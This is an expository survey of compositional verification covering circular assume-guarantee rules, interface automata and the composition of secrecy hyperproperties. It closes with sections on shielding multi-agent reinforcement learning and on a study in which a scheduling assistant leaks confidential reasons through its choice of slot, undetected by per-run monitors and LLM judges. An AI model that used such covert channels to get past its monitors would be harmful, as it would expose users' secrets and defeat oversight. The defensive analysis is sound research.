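The drawback of hypercontracts is a much larger space of possible specifications. Four one-bit variables have 16 combinations of values, which form 65,536 different sets of behaviours. There are 2 to the power of 65,536 sets of those sets, far too many to list. Incer and colleagues therefore also define conic hypercontracts, which have a finite description. These cover requirements, such as non-interference, that stay true when a component loses some of its behaviours.

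## Circular reasoning between components and when it is sound

The basic rule for joining two contracts works only if one component meets the other's assumption unconditionally. In many systems, each component's proof relies on the other component, as with the lift's door and motor. Rushby's *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (2001) gives a real example from the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant computer networks. Its computers need synchronised clocks to agree on which of them are in the working group, but they need to know who is in the group to synchronise their clocks.

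Let p be the door's guarantee and q the motor's. The two proofs show "if q, then p" and "if p, then q". We cannot conclude that p and q are true, because both implications also hold when p and q are false.

### Induction over time

A delay can make the argument sound. Suppose two agents each keep a list of payees, and at every step each agent replaces its list with the one the other agent held a step earlier. Let p mean that the first agent's list contains only approved payees, and let q mean the same for the second agent's list. If both lists start with only approved payees, we can prove two statements separately:

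- p holds at step 0, and it holds at step n + 1 if q has held at every step from 0 to n.
- q holds at step 0, and it holds at step n + 1 if p has held at every step from 0 to n.

The usual notation for the first statement is q ▷ p, read as "q constrains p". It means that p can fail only after q has failed. The second statement is p ▷ q.

Together, the two statements imply by induction that p and q hold at every step. Both hold at step 0. Suppose that both have held from step 0 to step n. The first statement then gives p at step n + 1 because q has held so far, and the second gives q at step n + 1 because p has held so far.

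The proof needs the starting condition. If both lists start with the same unapproved payee, the agents pass it back and forth for ever.

The circular argument also needs the delay. If each list only had to match the other's current list, two lists with the same unapproved payee would satisfy both conditions. Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues warn in *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice* that hardware engineers can create such zero-delay loops by accident. Verification tools report a loop in the circuit itself, but not one that runs partly through the circuit and partly through the properties the engineers want to prove.

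### Why liveness breaks the induction

A safety property that fails must fail at some first step, and the induction rules out any such step. A liveness property can fail without failing at any particular step, so the induction does not rule out its failure. In Rushby's example, the variables x and y both start at 0. One process waits until y is 1 and then sets x to 1. The other waits until x is 1 and then sets y to 1. The first process guarantees that x eventually becomes 1 if y eventually does, and the second guarantees the reverse. Together, they can wait for each other forever, leaving both variables at 0.

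Agarwal and colleagues describe the same problem in a simplified version of a real chip design. A "master" unit requests reads and writes from a "slave" unit, and each unit has a queue with room for two responses. The slave has four responses to send, in this order: the first half of a read, two write acknowledgements, and the second half of the read. The first two fill the master's queue. The master cannot accept the second acknowledgement until it has the rest of the read, and the slave cannot send the rest of the read until the master accepts the acknowledgement.

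The design has two liveness requirements. The master must eventually accept every acknowledgement, and the slave must eventually complete every read it has started. A model checker, a program that examines all the states a system can reach, proved each requirement for its own unit by assuming that the other requirement held. When it checked the two units together, both requirements failed.

### McMillan's repair

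McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999) extended the delay to liveness properties. Such a property usually consists of a claim for each time t, for example that a request made at time t eventually gets an answer. In McMillan's rule, the proof of one component's claim for time t may assume the other's claim only for times up to t − 1.

If either claim were ever false, there would be a first time t for which at least one was false. Both claims would be true for all earlier times, so the proofs would show that both were true for t as well, which is a contradiction. The argument only requires each claim to be either true or false, even if nobody watching the run could know at time t that an answer will never come.

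McMillan applied the rule to a processor that can execute instructions out of order. An instruction finishes only if its inputs arrive, which requires the instructions that produce them to finish. Those instructions always enter the processor at least one time unit earlier, so to prove that inputs arrive for an instruction that enters at time t, we need to assume only that instructions that entered by t − 1 finish. The proof that an instruction finishes if its inputs arrive needs no such delay, because one delay in each cycle of dependencies is enough. The full proof covers any number of registers and execution units, and its five checks took 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz computer.

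The rule also blocks the two faulty arguments above. For the waiting processes, the proof about x at time 0 could assume nothing about y, and the first process alone does not ensure that x ever becomes 1. For the chip, Agarwal and colleagues showed that any attempt to apply McMillan's rule includes a check that fails.

Adding deadlines also exposes the deadlock, because it turns both requirements into safety properties. No pair of deadlines lets both checks pass. For example, if the master has 8 clock cycles to accept an acknowledgement, the slave's check fails when the slave's deadline for completing a read is 11 cycles or less, and the master's check fails when that deadline is 10 cycles or more.

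### What earlier rules required

In *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), Misra and Chandy specified each process by a pair of assertions, much like a precondition and a postcondition. Their processes could communicate only through messages, and their proofs covered properties that hold throughout a run or when it ends. Jones's rely and guarantee conditions cover processes that share variables.

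In *Composing Specifications* (1993), Abadi and Lamport considered a system of n components in which component i guarantees Mᵢ under an assumption Eᵢ. They aimed to prove that the whole system guarantees M under an assumption E. According to McMillan, their method could handle circular proofs only for safety properties.

Abadi and Lamport wrote assume-guarantee specifications in the form "E implies M", but later found this form too weak because it permits a run in which the component breaks M first and the environment breaks E afterwards.

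Verification tools can miss bugs for a similar reason. In another example from Agarwal and colleagues, one unit adds packets to an eight-place buffer, another removes them, and a 4-bit counter tracks how many packets the buffer holds. If a bug makes the second unit remove a packet from an empty buffer, the counter wraps round from 0 to 15. The buffer now appears overfull, so the assumption about the first unit is violated one step after the bug. Some tools discard runs that cannot continue without violating an assumption, so they discard every run that contains the bug and report the second unit as correct.

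In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport require a component's guarantee M to stay true at least one step longer than its environment assumption E. A component therefore violates its specification if it breaks M before the environment breaks E, whatever the environment does later.

Their 1995 rule also allows liveness guarantees, but each component's assumption must follow from the safety parts of the other specifications. Namjoshi and Trefler, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, give an example of a proof this excludes. One process repeatedly copies y to x. Another repeatedly sets y to true and leaves it true until x is true. Together they make x true again and again. The proof for the first process has to assume that y keeps becoming true, which the rule does not allow because it is a liveness property.

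Abadi and Lamport also used circular reasoning to replace abstract components with detailed ones. In an example from *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems*, two processes share the numbers a and b. In the abstract design, the first process cannot change a while b > a, and the second cannot change b while a > b. A more detailed version of the first process takes several steps to update a and works correctly only if b does not change while a > b, which the abstract design already ensures. We can therefore check each detailed process without looking at the details of the other.

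### A rule with three premises

Abd Elkader (2016), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, uses a circular rule for safety properties that software can apply automatically. To prove that M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P, we choose two assumptions, g₁ and g₂, and show that:

1. M₁ satisfies g₂ ▷ g₁.
2. M₂ satisfies g₁ ▷ g₂.
3. Every trace that satisfies both g₁ and g₂ satisfies P.

The first two premises give g₁ and g₂ by induction, and the third then gives P.

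In Abd Elkader's example, the components In and Out share two actions, "send" and "ack" (short for acknowledge). A shared action happens only when both components take part. The property P requires the shared actions to alternate, starting with a send.

Neither component ensures this alone. In normally takes part in a send and then an ack, but it can also take part in an extra ack before the next send. Out normally does the same, but it can take part in a second send when an ack is due. The proof works with these assumptions:

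- g₁: there are never two sends in a row.
- g₂: every odd-numbered shared action (the first, the third and so on) is a send.

The component In satisfies the first premise because it follows each send with an ack as long as every odd-numbered action has been a send. Its extra ack would violate g₂, but the first premise requires only g₁ from In.

Out satisfies the second premise. As long as there have never been two sends in a row, Out starts every round with a send, and these sends are the odd-numbered actions. A second send in the same round would be an even-numbered action, which g₂ allows.

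For the third premise, g₂ makes the first action a send, so g₁ makes the second an ack, and the actions continue to alternate.

A two-state machine can express each of these assumptions, while the non-circular rule used a three-state assumption for the same example. A non-circular assumption must cover everything Out can do, including the second send that never happens when In is present. In the circular rule, g₁ and g₂ only have to cover what the components do together.

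### Whether one rule can cover every valid case

The naive circular rule is unsound, so a natural remedy is to add a side condition that restricts its use. Maier (2003) proved in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that this remedy is limited, because a circular rule that is compositional and sound must be incomplete.

Maier calls a rule complete if its side condition is true whenever the premises and the conclusion are true. He calls it compositional if no premise involves both components and the side condition depends on a finite number of yes-or-no tests, none of which involves both components. Maier proves that no circular rule can be sound, complete and compositional if the systems it covers are varied enough, as ordinary sets of traces are.

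We can illustrate the proof with a vault that opens only if two officers turn their keys in the same hour. Each officer may turn their key only in one particular hour. If p and q are both "the vault stays shut", the premises of the naive rule are trivially true, since they amount to "if the vault stays shut, it stays shut". The conclusion is true if the officers have different hours and false if they have the same hour, so a sound and complete side condition must distinguish these cases.

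Suppose the side condition uses ten yes-or-no tests on the first officer. These tests have at most 1,024 combinations of answers, so among 1,025 possible hours, at least two, j and k, give the same answers. If the second officer's hour is k, the side condition has the same value whether the first officer's hour is j or k, but it should be true for j and false for k. Adding more tests doesn't help, because the number of possible hours is unlimited.

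Namjoshi and Trefler developed a compositional circular rule that is both sound and complete after finding that McMillan's rule is incomplete even for some simple systems. In their example, two jugglers start with a token in each hand. At every step, each juggler moves a token from the left hand to the right and catches the token from the other's right hand. All four hands stay full, but McMillan's rule cannot prove that the left hands stay full, because the proof would need to assume something about the right hands.

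Their rule adds an auxiliary assertion for each component. To prove that g₁ and g₂ always hold, we choose h₁ and h₂ and show that:

- M₁ satisfies (g₂ ∧ h₂) ▷ (h₁ ∧ (h₂ ⇒ g₁)).
- M₂ satisfies (g₁ ∧ h₁) ▷ (h₂ ∧ (h₁ ⇒ g₂)).

If all four assertions have held up to step n, the premises imply h₁ and h₂ at step n + 1, and g₁ and g₂ then follow. For the jugglers, h₁ and h₂ are the assertions that the right hands are full. Using h₁ and h₂ this way resembles strengthening an invariant until every step preserves it.

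The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of completeness. Maier calls a rule complete if it accepts every valid argument from the given premises, while Namjoshi and Trefler call it complete if every true conclusion can be proved from some set of premises. Maier points out that a sound compositional circular rule can be complete in the second sense only if it has auxiliary assertions that do not appear in the conclusion.

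For example, if the officers' hours are 3 and 5, h₁ can be "the first key turns only in hour 3" and h₂ can be "the second key turns only in hour 5". These assertions contain the information that a fixed set of tests might miss, but someone has to find them.

### Whether circularity adds power

Namjoshi and Trefler also show how to translate any proof by their circular rule into a non-circular proof and back. The non-circular proof uses the circular rule's first premise as its intermediate assertion. M₁ satisfies this assertion without any assumption about M₂, and M₂ together with the assertion ensures g₁ and g₂.

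For properties in linear temporal logic, the standard language for stating what always or eventually happens, circularity therefore adds no proving power. But Abd Elkader notes that the translated proof still contains ▷, so it still needs induction over time. The advantage of circular rules is practical, because they match how engineers think about components that exchange messages, and their assumptions can be smaller.

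### Shields for agents that depend on each other

Circular reasoning now has a use in reinforcement learning, where AI agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield removes unsafe actions from an agent's options. If each agent in a team has its own shield, the team needs no central controller while it runs.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1, and the team's reward is highest when the first chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each shield has to account for anything the other agent might do, both must block 1, which rules out the team's best option. But if the second agent's shield guarantees that it chooses 0, the first agent's shield can allow 1.

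A contract in this method is a list of safety obligations, one for each agent, and each agent may rely on all the others' obligations. Before training, software certifies a contract in two stages. It first checks that the obligations together imply the team's safety requirement. It then looks for a set W of states in which the shields can keep the agents:

1. Start with every combination of a state of the environment and a record of whether each obligation still holds.
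2. Remove the states in which an obligation has already failed.
3. Remove any state where the shields cannot give each agent a non-empty set of permitted actions such that every combination of those actions leads only to states that remain.
4. Repeat the third step until nothing more needs removing. The remaining states form W.

The contract passes if W contains the initial state. Adalat and colleagues prove that if it passes and the agents take only permitted actions, every obligation and the team's requirement hold throughout the run. The proof is again by induction over time. The run starts in W, and every permitted combination of actions keeps it there.

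The circular assumptions are safe because the software checks all the obligations at once. Although the finished shields work separately, this joint certification has to examine the combined actions of all the agents, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The experiments covered six simulated environments and 15 variants of learning algorithms, with two or three learning agents in each environment:

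| Environment | Agents | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Separate shields possible without contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars driving in a line | 2 | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Routes across a grid | 2 | 4,097 | 81 | no |
| Trains on a single track | 2 | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Collecting food together | 2 | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Holding doors open | 3 | 2 | 1 | no |
| Warehouse robots | 2 | 1,369 | 16 | no |

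In the door environment, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without a contract, the other two might walk away, so the runner's shield keeps it out of the doorways. The certified contract requires them to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

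In the three environments where ordinary separate shields were possible, contracts increased the team's reward and brought it closer to that of a shielded learner with central control. Each result comes from only three runs, and the teams were too small to show how well certification scales.

The safety guarantee also requires that the model be finite and capture everything relevant to the obligations, and that each agent can work out its permitted actions from what it observes. The team can achieve its best safe behaviour only if one of the certified contracts allows it.

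During training, the software can switch between certified contracts to find one that earns more reward. The safety theorem covers these switches only between episodes, when the environment restarts in a state the new contract covers. During an episode, the current state might lie outside the new contract's W, so switching then would need its own proof.

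## Interface theories and the test of compatibility

Circular rules need an assumption and a guarantee for every component in the loop. Early in a design, engineers may have specified only two components out of fifty. They can't yet prove that the system works, but they can use an interface theory to test whether these two components could work together in any system. Two components are compatible if at least one environment lets them run together without error, and the test also calculates what that environment has to do.

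In *What is an Interface?*, Henzinger explains the idea with a part that divides one natural number, x, by another, y, to give z. There are two ways to specify it:

- As a component: if y ≠ 0, then z = x/y.
- As an interface: y ≠ 0 and z = x/y.

The component specification covers every environment and permits any output when y is 0. The interface specification excludes environments that set y to 0, much as a compiler rejects a procedure call with the wrong type of argument. A component specification is well formed if it permits some output for every pair of inputs. An interface specification is well formed if at least one combination of inputs and output satisfies it, because the part can then be used in at least one environment.

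### Interface automata

Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced interface automata in 2001 to describe the order in which components exchange messages. An interface automaton has a set of states, one of which is the starting state, and steps between them. Each step carries an action of one of three kinds:

- an input, which the component receives (written with a question mark)
- an output, which the component sends (written with an exclamation mark)
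- an internal action, which the environment cannot see.

An automaton does not have to accept every input in every state. Lüttgen and Vogler (2013), in *Modal Interface Automata*, explain that a component cannot block an incoming message, so a message that arrives in a state with no step for it counts as a catastrophic failure. Leaving out an input therefore expresses an assumption that nobody will send it in that state, while leaving out an output expresses a guarantee that the component will not send it.

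One of Henzinger's examples has a sender that passes a user's messages to a network. The network answers each transmission with "ack" if it succeeded or "nack" if it failed. After one nack, the sender tries again, and after a second, it reports failure to the user:

| Sender's state | Possible steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | msg? → 1 |
| 1 | send! → 2 |
| 2 | ack? → 5, or nack? → 3 |
| 3 | send! → 4 |
| 4 | ack? → 5, or nack? → 6 |
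| 5 | ok! → 0 |
| 6 | fail! → 0 |

The user has two states. In state A, it sends msg and moves to B. In state B, it accepts ok and returns to A. The action "fail" is one of the user's inputs, but neither state accepts it.

### Removing the states that lead to error

To combine two automata, we first form their product, whose states are pairs of states. When one automaton sends an action that the other receives, both take the step together, and the action becomes internal to the product. For any other action, one automaton moves and the other stays where it is.

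Of the 14 pairs of sender and user states, only seven are reachable: (0, A) and (1, B) to (6, B). A pair is an error state if one automaton can send a shared action that the other does not accept. The only reachable error state is (6, B), where the sender can send fail and the user cannot accept it.

We then prune the product:

1. Remove every error state.
2. Remove any state from which an output or an internal action leads to a removed state.
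3. Repeat the second step until nothing more needs removing.

If the starting state is among the states that remain, the two automata are compatible, and those states form the interface of the pair. The second step ignores inputs because the environment need not send them.

In the example, the pair enters (6, B) only if the network sends a nack while the pair is in state (4, B). Pruning therefore removes only (6, B). State (4, B) now accepts ack but not nack, so the pair's interface assumes that the network never rejects the same message twice. Neither original interface made this assumption.

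Pruning can also remove states that are not errors themselves. In an example from Lüttgen and Vogler, a nack makes the sending component output "reset" and then "retry", but its client does not accept "retry". Once the nack has arrived, the environment cannot prevent the error, so pruning also removes the state before the reset. The remaining assumption is that the network never sends a nack. Under a pessimistic view, these two components are incompatible because an error is possible.

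Pruning amounts to solving a game. The components choose the outputs and internal actions, the environment chooses the inputs, and the environment wins if it can avoid error states forever. Henzinger notes that solving it takes time proportional to the number of states and steps in the product. If the environment must also let the components keep moving, the time becomes quadratic.

The optimistic test becomes stricter as components are added to a design. If we add a network that can reject a message any number of times, every action becomes internal, so pruning works back from the error to the starting state, and the three components are incompatible. If the network instead rejects each message at most once, no error is reachable and no assumption about nacks remains. Once the system is complete, no environment remains whose behavior could prevent an error, so the optimistic and pessimistic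 tests give the same result.

### Alternating refinement

A replacement for the sender must accept at least the inputs that the original accepts, and send at most the outputs that the original may send. Alternating refinement applies this condition state by state. A state Q of the replacement refines a state q of the original if:

- for every input that takes q to q′, the same input takes Q to some Q′ that refines q′
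- for every output that takes Q to Q′, the same output takes q to some q′ that Q′ refines.

The replacement refines the original if its starting state refines the original's. The full definition also lets the original take internal steps before it matches an output. The relation is called alternating simulation because the replacement has to match the original's inputs, while the original has to match the replacement's outputs.

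Requiring every trace of the replacement to be a trace of the original would not be enough. A sender with no step for nack meets that requirement but fails as soon as the network rejects a message.

Henzinger gives an example of a valid replacement, a sender with an extra input, "once", that makes it try to send a message only once. A user that accepts fail in state B and otherwise behaves as before also refines the original user. With this new user, (6, B) is no longer an error state, so the assumption about the network is no longer needed.

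### Designing components in parallel

De Alfaro and Henzinger, in *Interface-based design*, name two properties that make interface automata useful to teams working separately.

In incremental design, engineers can check whether some components are compatible before they know the interfaces of the rest. They can add components in any order, because an optimistic check never rejects a pair that a later component could make safe.

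Independent implementability means that teams can refine compatible interfaces separately. If a and b are compatible, A refines a, and B refines b, then A and B are compatible and A ∥ B refines a ∥ b. This holds because B sends only what b might have sent, and A accepts everything that a would have accepted. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the replacements introduce no new errors.

A replacement with extra inputs can receive actions meant for another component. If the user already sends an action called "once" to another component, Henzinger's new sender would receive it too, possibly in a state that does not accept it. Lüttgen and Vogler avoid this problem by requiring the replacement to have the same inputs and outputs as the original.

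Henzinger contrasts this top-down rule with the usual rule in methods for verifying finished components. Under that rule, if A and B work together, and a and b are simplified models of them, then a and b also work together and a ∥ b is a correct simplification of A ∥ B. Engineers can therefore verify the simplified models instead of the finished system, but they can't use the rule to show that components two teams have yet to build will work together.

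### Interfaces compared with contracts

An assume-guarantee contract keeps its assumption and guarantee in two separate sets, while an interface combines them in one object. Nuzzo, Iannopollo and colleagues (2014), in *From Relational Interfaces to Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, translate relational interfaces into contracts to see what changes. A relational interface is a formula about a component's inputs and outputs that, in the simplest case, must hold at every step.

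In one of their examples, the first part receives x and outputs some y ≥ x. The second part receives y and assumes y ≥ 0. Composing the interfaces requires the second part's assumption to hold for every y that the first part might choose:

for all y, if y ≥ x, then y ≥ 0

This simplifies to x ≥ 0, which the environment can ensure because it controls x.

Composing the corresponding contracts gives the assumption "if y ≥ x at every step, then y ≥ 0 at every step". This still includes y, which the environment does not control. It also allows x = −1 with y = −3, because the first component has then broken its guarantee. This happens because the contract formula treats all variables alike, whereas interface composition accounts for which component chooses each value.

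Nuzzo and colleagues recover x ≥ 0 by adding an operation that removes the outputs from the assumption. The software tool Pacti does something similar for its numerical contracts. The operation is harder for assumptions in linear temporal logic, because removing a variable can leave a condition that the logic cannot express.

The difference matters most when two parts do not fit. If the first part can output any y, the interface formula becomes false and the mismatch is obvious. The composed contract instead assumes y ≥ 0 at every step, which looks reasonable unless the reader notices that y is an output of the pair.

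A relational interface of this kind, however, can state only safety properties, while the sets in a contract can also include liveness properties. Separate assumptions also make it easier to see who is responsible for what, so *Interface Input/Output Automata*, by Larsen, Nyman and Wąsowski, uses one automaton for the assumption and another for the guarantee.

The two approaches are closely related mathematically. *Moving from Specifications to Contracts in Component-based Design* (Bauer, David and colleagues, 2012) shows how to build contracts from any specification theory whose composition preserves refinement, with one specification as the assumption and another as the guarantee. Its test for whether two such contracts can be composed is optimistic, because it requires only that some environment would help each component meet the other's assumption.

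Íncer Romeo, Villa and colleagues (2020), in *The Quotient in Preorder Theories*, found that the same formula gives the specification of a missing part in both theories. If P specifies the whole system and Q the existing part, the missing part is

(P⊤ ∥ Q)⊤

For interface automata, ⊤ swaps inputs and outputs. For contracts, it swaps the assumption and the guarantee.

### Modal interfaces

Under alternating refinement, a component that accepts every input and never sends anything refines every interface with the same inputs and outputs. Lüttgen and Vogler call such a component a black hole. A black hole could therefore replace the sender in the example. No message would reach the network and the user would wait forever, but no error state would be reachable.

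Larsen, Nyman and Wąsowski give each step a modality, "must" or "may", in *Modal I/O Automata for Interface and Product Line Theories*. A replacement has to keep every "must" step and can add only steps that the original allows as "may" steps. Modal interfaces let the designer choose the modality of each input and output, whereas ordinary interface automata treat every accepted input as a "must" and every output as only a "may".

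Their example is a data-link component that passes packets to a physical network. Transmitting a packet is a must, because the component would be useless without it. Reporting a failure is also a must. Asking the hardware whether the link is up is a may, because some implementations do not need to ask.

Marking an output as a must rules out the black hole. Larsen and colleagues describe this as expressing liveness, but a must requires only that the component be able to send the output in that state. Whether the component eventually sends it can still depend on which of its possible steps it takes.

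Lüttgen and Vogler report a serious fault in the first version of the theory. Parallel composition did not preserve its refinement relation, so replacing a component with a valid refinement could invalidate the combination. Their own version restricts inputs, which are either required or implicitly allowed, but outputs can still be musts. They prove that composition preserves refinement under these rules.

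### Wrong answers and leftover assumptions

Compatible components can still produce wrong results. Interface automata describe which messages a component sends and when, so a sender that garbles every message passes the compatibility test as long as it sends and answers in the right order. So does a payment service that sends its confirmations in the right order but charges the wrong amount. Typed protocols also check the order of messages. Henzinger considers compatibility checking harder than type checking but easier than full verification of behaviour.

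Some extensions give engineers more to specify and check than order alone. Tripakis, Lickly and colleagues developed relational interfaces, described in *On Relational Interfaces*, because earlier theories often could not describe even a component that receives n and returns n + 1. *Information-Flow Interfaces* (2020) adds requirements that information not flow from one variable to another.

The assumption left after pruning is also easy to overlook. When Larsen and colleagues combine their data-link component with a client that does not accept failure reports, the two are compatible only if the physical link never goes down, which no network engineer could guarantee. The check yields a condition that rules out a possible crash, but someone still has to prove that the condition holds, add a component that enforces it, or give the client a way to handle failure.

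## Properties that are lost when parts are combined

Most contracts and interfaces describe what a component may do in a single run, but some requirements can fail even when each run is acceptable on its own. Secrecy is the best-known example. Two components that each keep a secret can reveal it when connected. Engineers can often still guarantee such a requirement by checking each component separately, but they have to prove a stronger condition for each component than the one they want for the whole system. The stronger condition usually rules out some harmless components too.

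### Requirements on sets of runs

A system whose set of traces is T satisfies an ordinary trace property P if T ⊆ P. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) define a hyperproperty H as a set of sets of traces. Each member of H is the complete set of traces of one allowed system, so a system satisfies H if T ∈ H.

Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, which consists of all the subsets of P, but some hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property. An example is the requirement that a service's mean response time over all its runs be below one second. A slow run is acceptable if the other runs are fast enough, so no set of allowed traces can express this requirement.

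Noninterference requires that secret inputs do not change public outputs. In the original version, which is for deterministic systems, for every trace t the system must also have a trace t′ with the same public inputs and outputs but no secret inputs. An observer who sees only the public events then cannot tell whether there were any secret inputs.

Many systems are nondeterministic, meaning they can respond to the same inputs in different ways. Generalized noninterference covers these systems by requiring that, for any two traces t₁ and t₂, the system also has a trace t₃ with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. Whatever a public observer sees is therefore compatible with any secret inputs.

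Some hyperproperties, called k-safety hyperproperties, are close to ordinary safety properties in that every violation shows up in finite parts of at most k traces. For example, a system that splits a secret into k shares might be required never to output all k across its runs. Observational determinism, a strict form of secrecy, is a 2-safety hyperproperty. It requires any two runs that look the same to the public at the start to keep looking the same.

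Clarkson and Schneider proved that a k-safety hyperproperty of one system is equivalent to a safety property of k copies running side by side. To prove observational determinism, we can run two copies with the same public data and different secrets, and look for an invariant which ensures that the public data stay equal. This method does not work for generalized noninterference, because that property requires certain traces to exist. No finite set of observations can refute it, since a required trace that has not been observed might still appear in another run.

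### Two secure components that leak when connected

McCullough, in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987), and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), showed that two systems with generalized noninterference can form a system without it. UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026) explains the result with two components called cat and dog. A slightly simplified version works like this:

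- Cat receives secret messages from outside and exchanges secret messages with dog.
- Dog exchanges secret messages only with cat.
- Either component can send the other a secret message at any time, whether or not it has received one.
- At some point, cat gives a public signal to stop counting. Each component then publishes whether the number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even.

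Cat and dog are each secure alone. If one has received three secret messages, it may have sent an odd or an even number, so both public answers are possible.

Now connect them, and assume that messages arrive instantly. Let e be the number of messages from outside and s the number that cat and dog send each other. Cat counts e + s, and dog counts s:

| e | s | Cat's answer | Dog's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
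| 0 | 3 | odd | odd |
| 1 | 3 | even | odd |
| 1 | 4 | odd | even |
| 2 | 4 | even | even |

The answers differ exactly when e is odd, so the public learns whether the number of secret messages from outside is odd or even. In cat's answer, s hides e much as an encryption key hides a message, but dog's answer reveals s.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) identified feedback as the cause of such failures. Generalized noninterference is preserved when one system only passes its outputs to another, but it can fail when the second also sends something back. If dog sent its messages to the outside world instead of to cat, its total would include messages that cat does not count, and comparing the two answers would reveal nothing about e.

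Feedback can break secrecy because the messages each system sends must match those the other receives. This excludes many combinations of traces, and may exclude the t₃ that secrecy requires. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback, and gave a way of connecting systems that preserves it when there is feedback.

Feedback can be hard to spot. In another example from the UC Davis lecture, Louie and Dewey receive no inputs, so they have no secrets to leak, and Hughie produces no outputs. Louie sends Hughie two messages through a buffer that holds one, then writes a 0 where everyone can read it. Dewey does the same through a separate buffer, but writes a 1. Hughie reads a secret bit and takes a message from Louie's buffer if the bit is 0, or from Dewey's if it is 1. Only the sender whose buffer Hughie has emptied can send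 its second message and write its public bit, so the public bit equals the secret one. The feedback is the sender's wait for a full buffer to empty, which was left out of the argument that the parts were secure.

McLean also estimated how much information a leak of this kind can carry, using McCullough's example of two systems that pass secret messages to each other in a loop. When given a public command to cancel, a system that holds no secret message reports "nothing to cancel" half the time. If there are no secret messages, both systems report this a quarter of the time. If a message is going round the loop, one system always holds it, so the two never both report "nothing to cancel". A malicious program with access to secrets can therefore signal to the public by inserting a message or blocking all of them. The connected systems leak about 0.17 bits per signal, even if each system alone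 is fast enough to leak nothing.

### Stronger conditions that survive composition

Abadi and Lamport's rules for circular reasoning cover only trace properties, so they do not apply to these requirements. Security researchers instead looked for stronger forms of noninterference that survive composition. McCullough proposed restrictiveness, which limits what a user can infer about secrets. According to *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990), connecting restrictive systems always produces a restrictive system. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) names forward correctability and separability as two other conditions that survive any composition.

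Forward correctability includes a test for a secret input that arrives immediately before a public one. If we add or remove the secret input, the system must still have a run with the same public events, whose secret outputs may differ only after the public input. Dog fails this test when a secret message arrives immediately before the signal to stop counting. Removing the message changes dog's total, and anything dog sends after the signal comes too late to restore it.

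Separability requires every history of secret inputs and outputs to be compatible with every history of public ones. Cat and dog both fail, because their secret histories determine whether their totals are odd or even. McLean notes that separability also excludes every system in which public events affect secret ones. A system that logs public activity and sends the log out on a secret channel fails, although it reveals no secrets to the public.

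Requiring a property to hold under composition may therefore rule out some useful designs. Mantel reduced this loss a little by finding a condition that is weaker than forward correctability and is still preserved under any composition.

Program-checking tools sometimes enforce security conditions that may not hold when systems are combined. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two systems can each satisfy the form of noninterference that Jif, JSFlow and several other tools enforce, but become insecure when they run in parallel.

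### Refinement can destroy secrecy

Replacing a component can also destroy secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without specifying how it chooses. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system meets the requirement that the possible outputs not depend on the secret. Now suppose the system is replaced by a version that always outputs the secret bit. Every trace of this version is also a trace of the original, so it is a valid refinement and keeps every trace property of the original, but it reveals the secret.

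The same can happen to dog. If a finished version never sends its own messages, its public answer reveals whether it received an odd number of messages.

Refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that stay true whenever a system loses some of its traces. These include all k-safety hyperproperties, because removing traces cannot create a violation. Generalized noninterference is not among them, because refinement may remove the trace t₃ it requires. A developer refining a design step by step can prove observational determinism instead, but that property forbids any random variation in what the public sees, even variation unrelated to secrets.

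### A scheduling assistant that passes every check

Gates now in use around AI agents mostly examine one action at a time, and at most one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak that none of these gates can detect reliably. A user asks an assistant to arrange a team meeting and allows it to reveal when the user is free or busy, but not why. In two runs, the calendar shows the same free and busy times. The assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it contains a confidential interview, so the offer reveals something about why the user is busy.

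Both slots are free, so each offer is acceptable on its own. But the choice between them depends on the reason for the busy slot, so someone who knows the pattern can infer from the offer that there is an interview. Two runs with the same public inputs and the same authorised view of the calendar must disclose the same things, a requirement that is a 2-safety hyperproperty.

Pandey and colleagues prove that if a monitor sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm, it detects no violation of this requirement. The proof is short:

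1. Take any run, and imagine a system that can produce only that run.
2. This system satisfies the requirement, because a run cannot differ from itself.
3. Flagging the run would therefore be a false alarm, so the monitor has to accept it.
4. Since this is true of every run, the monitor never flags anything.

A more capable monitor would not help if it still judged actions one at a time. Nine language models judged the assistant's actions this way in ten scenarios, with three repetitions each. Eight never blocked an action. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked one in 3 of the 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 trials with no leak. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

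The theorem does not apply to monitors that are allowed to raise false alarms. A gate could block every offer once the assistant has read why slots are busy, which would stop all such leaks along with many harmless offers. Pandey and colleagues also mention that the leak can be prevented without being detected, by giving the assistant only the free and busy times so that its choice of slot cannot depend on the reasons. This restricts what one component receives, so the requirement can still be enforced one component at a time, but the assistant loses any legitimate benefit from knowing the reasons.

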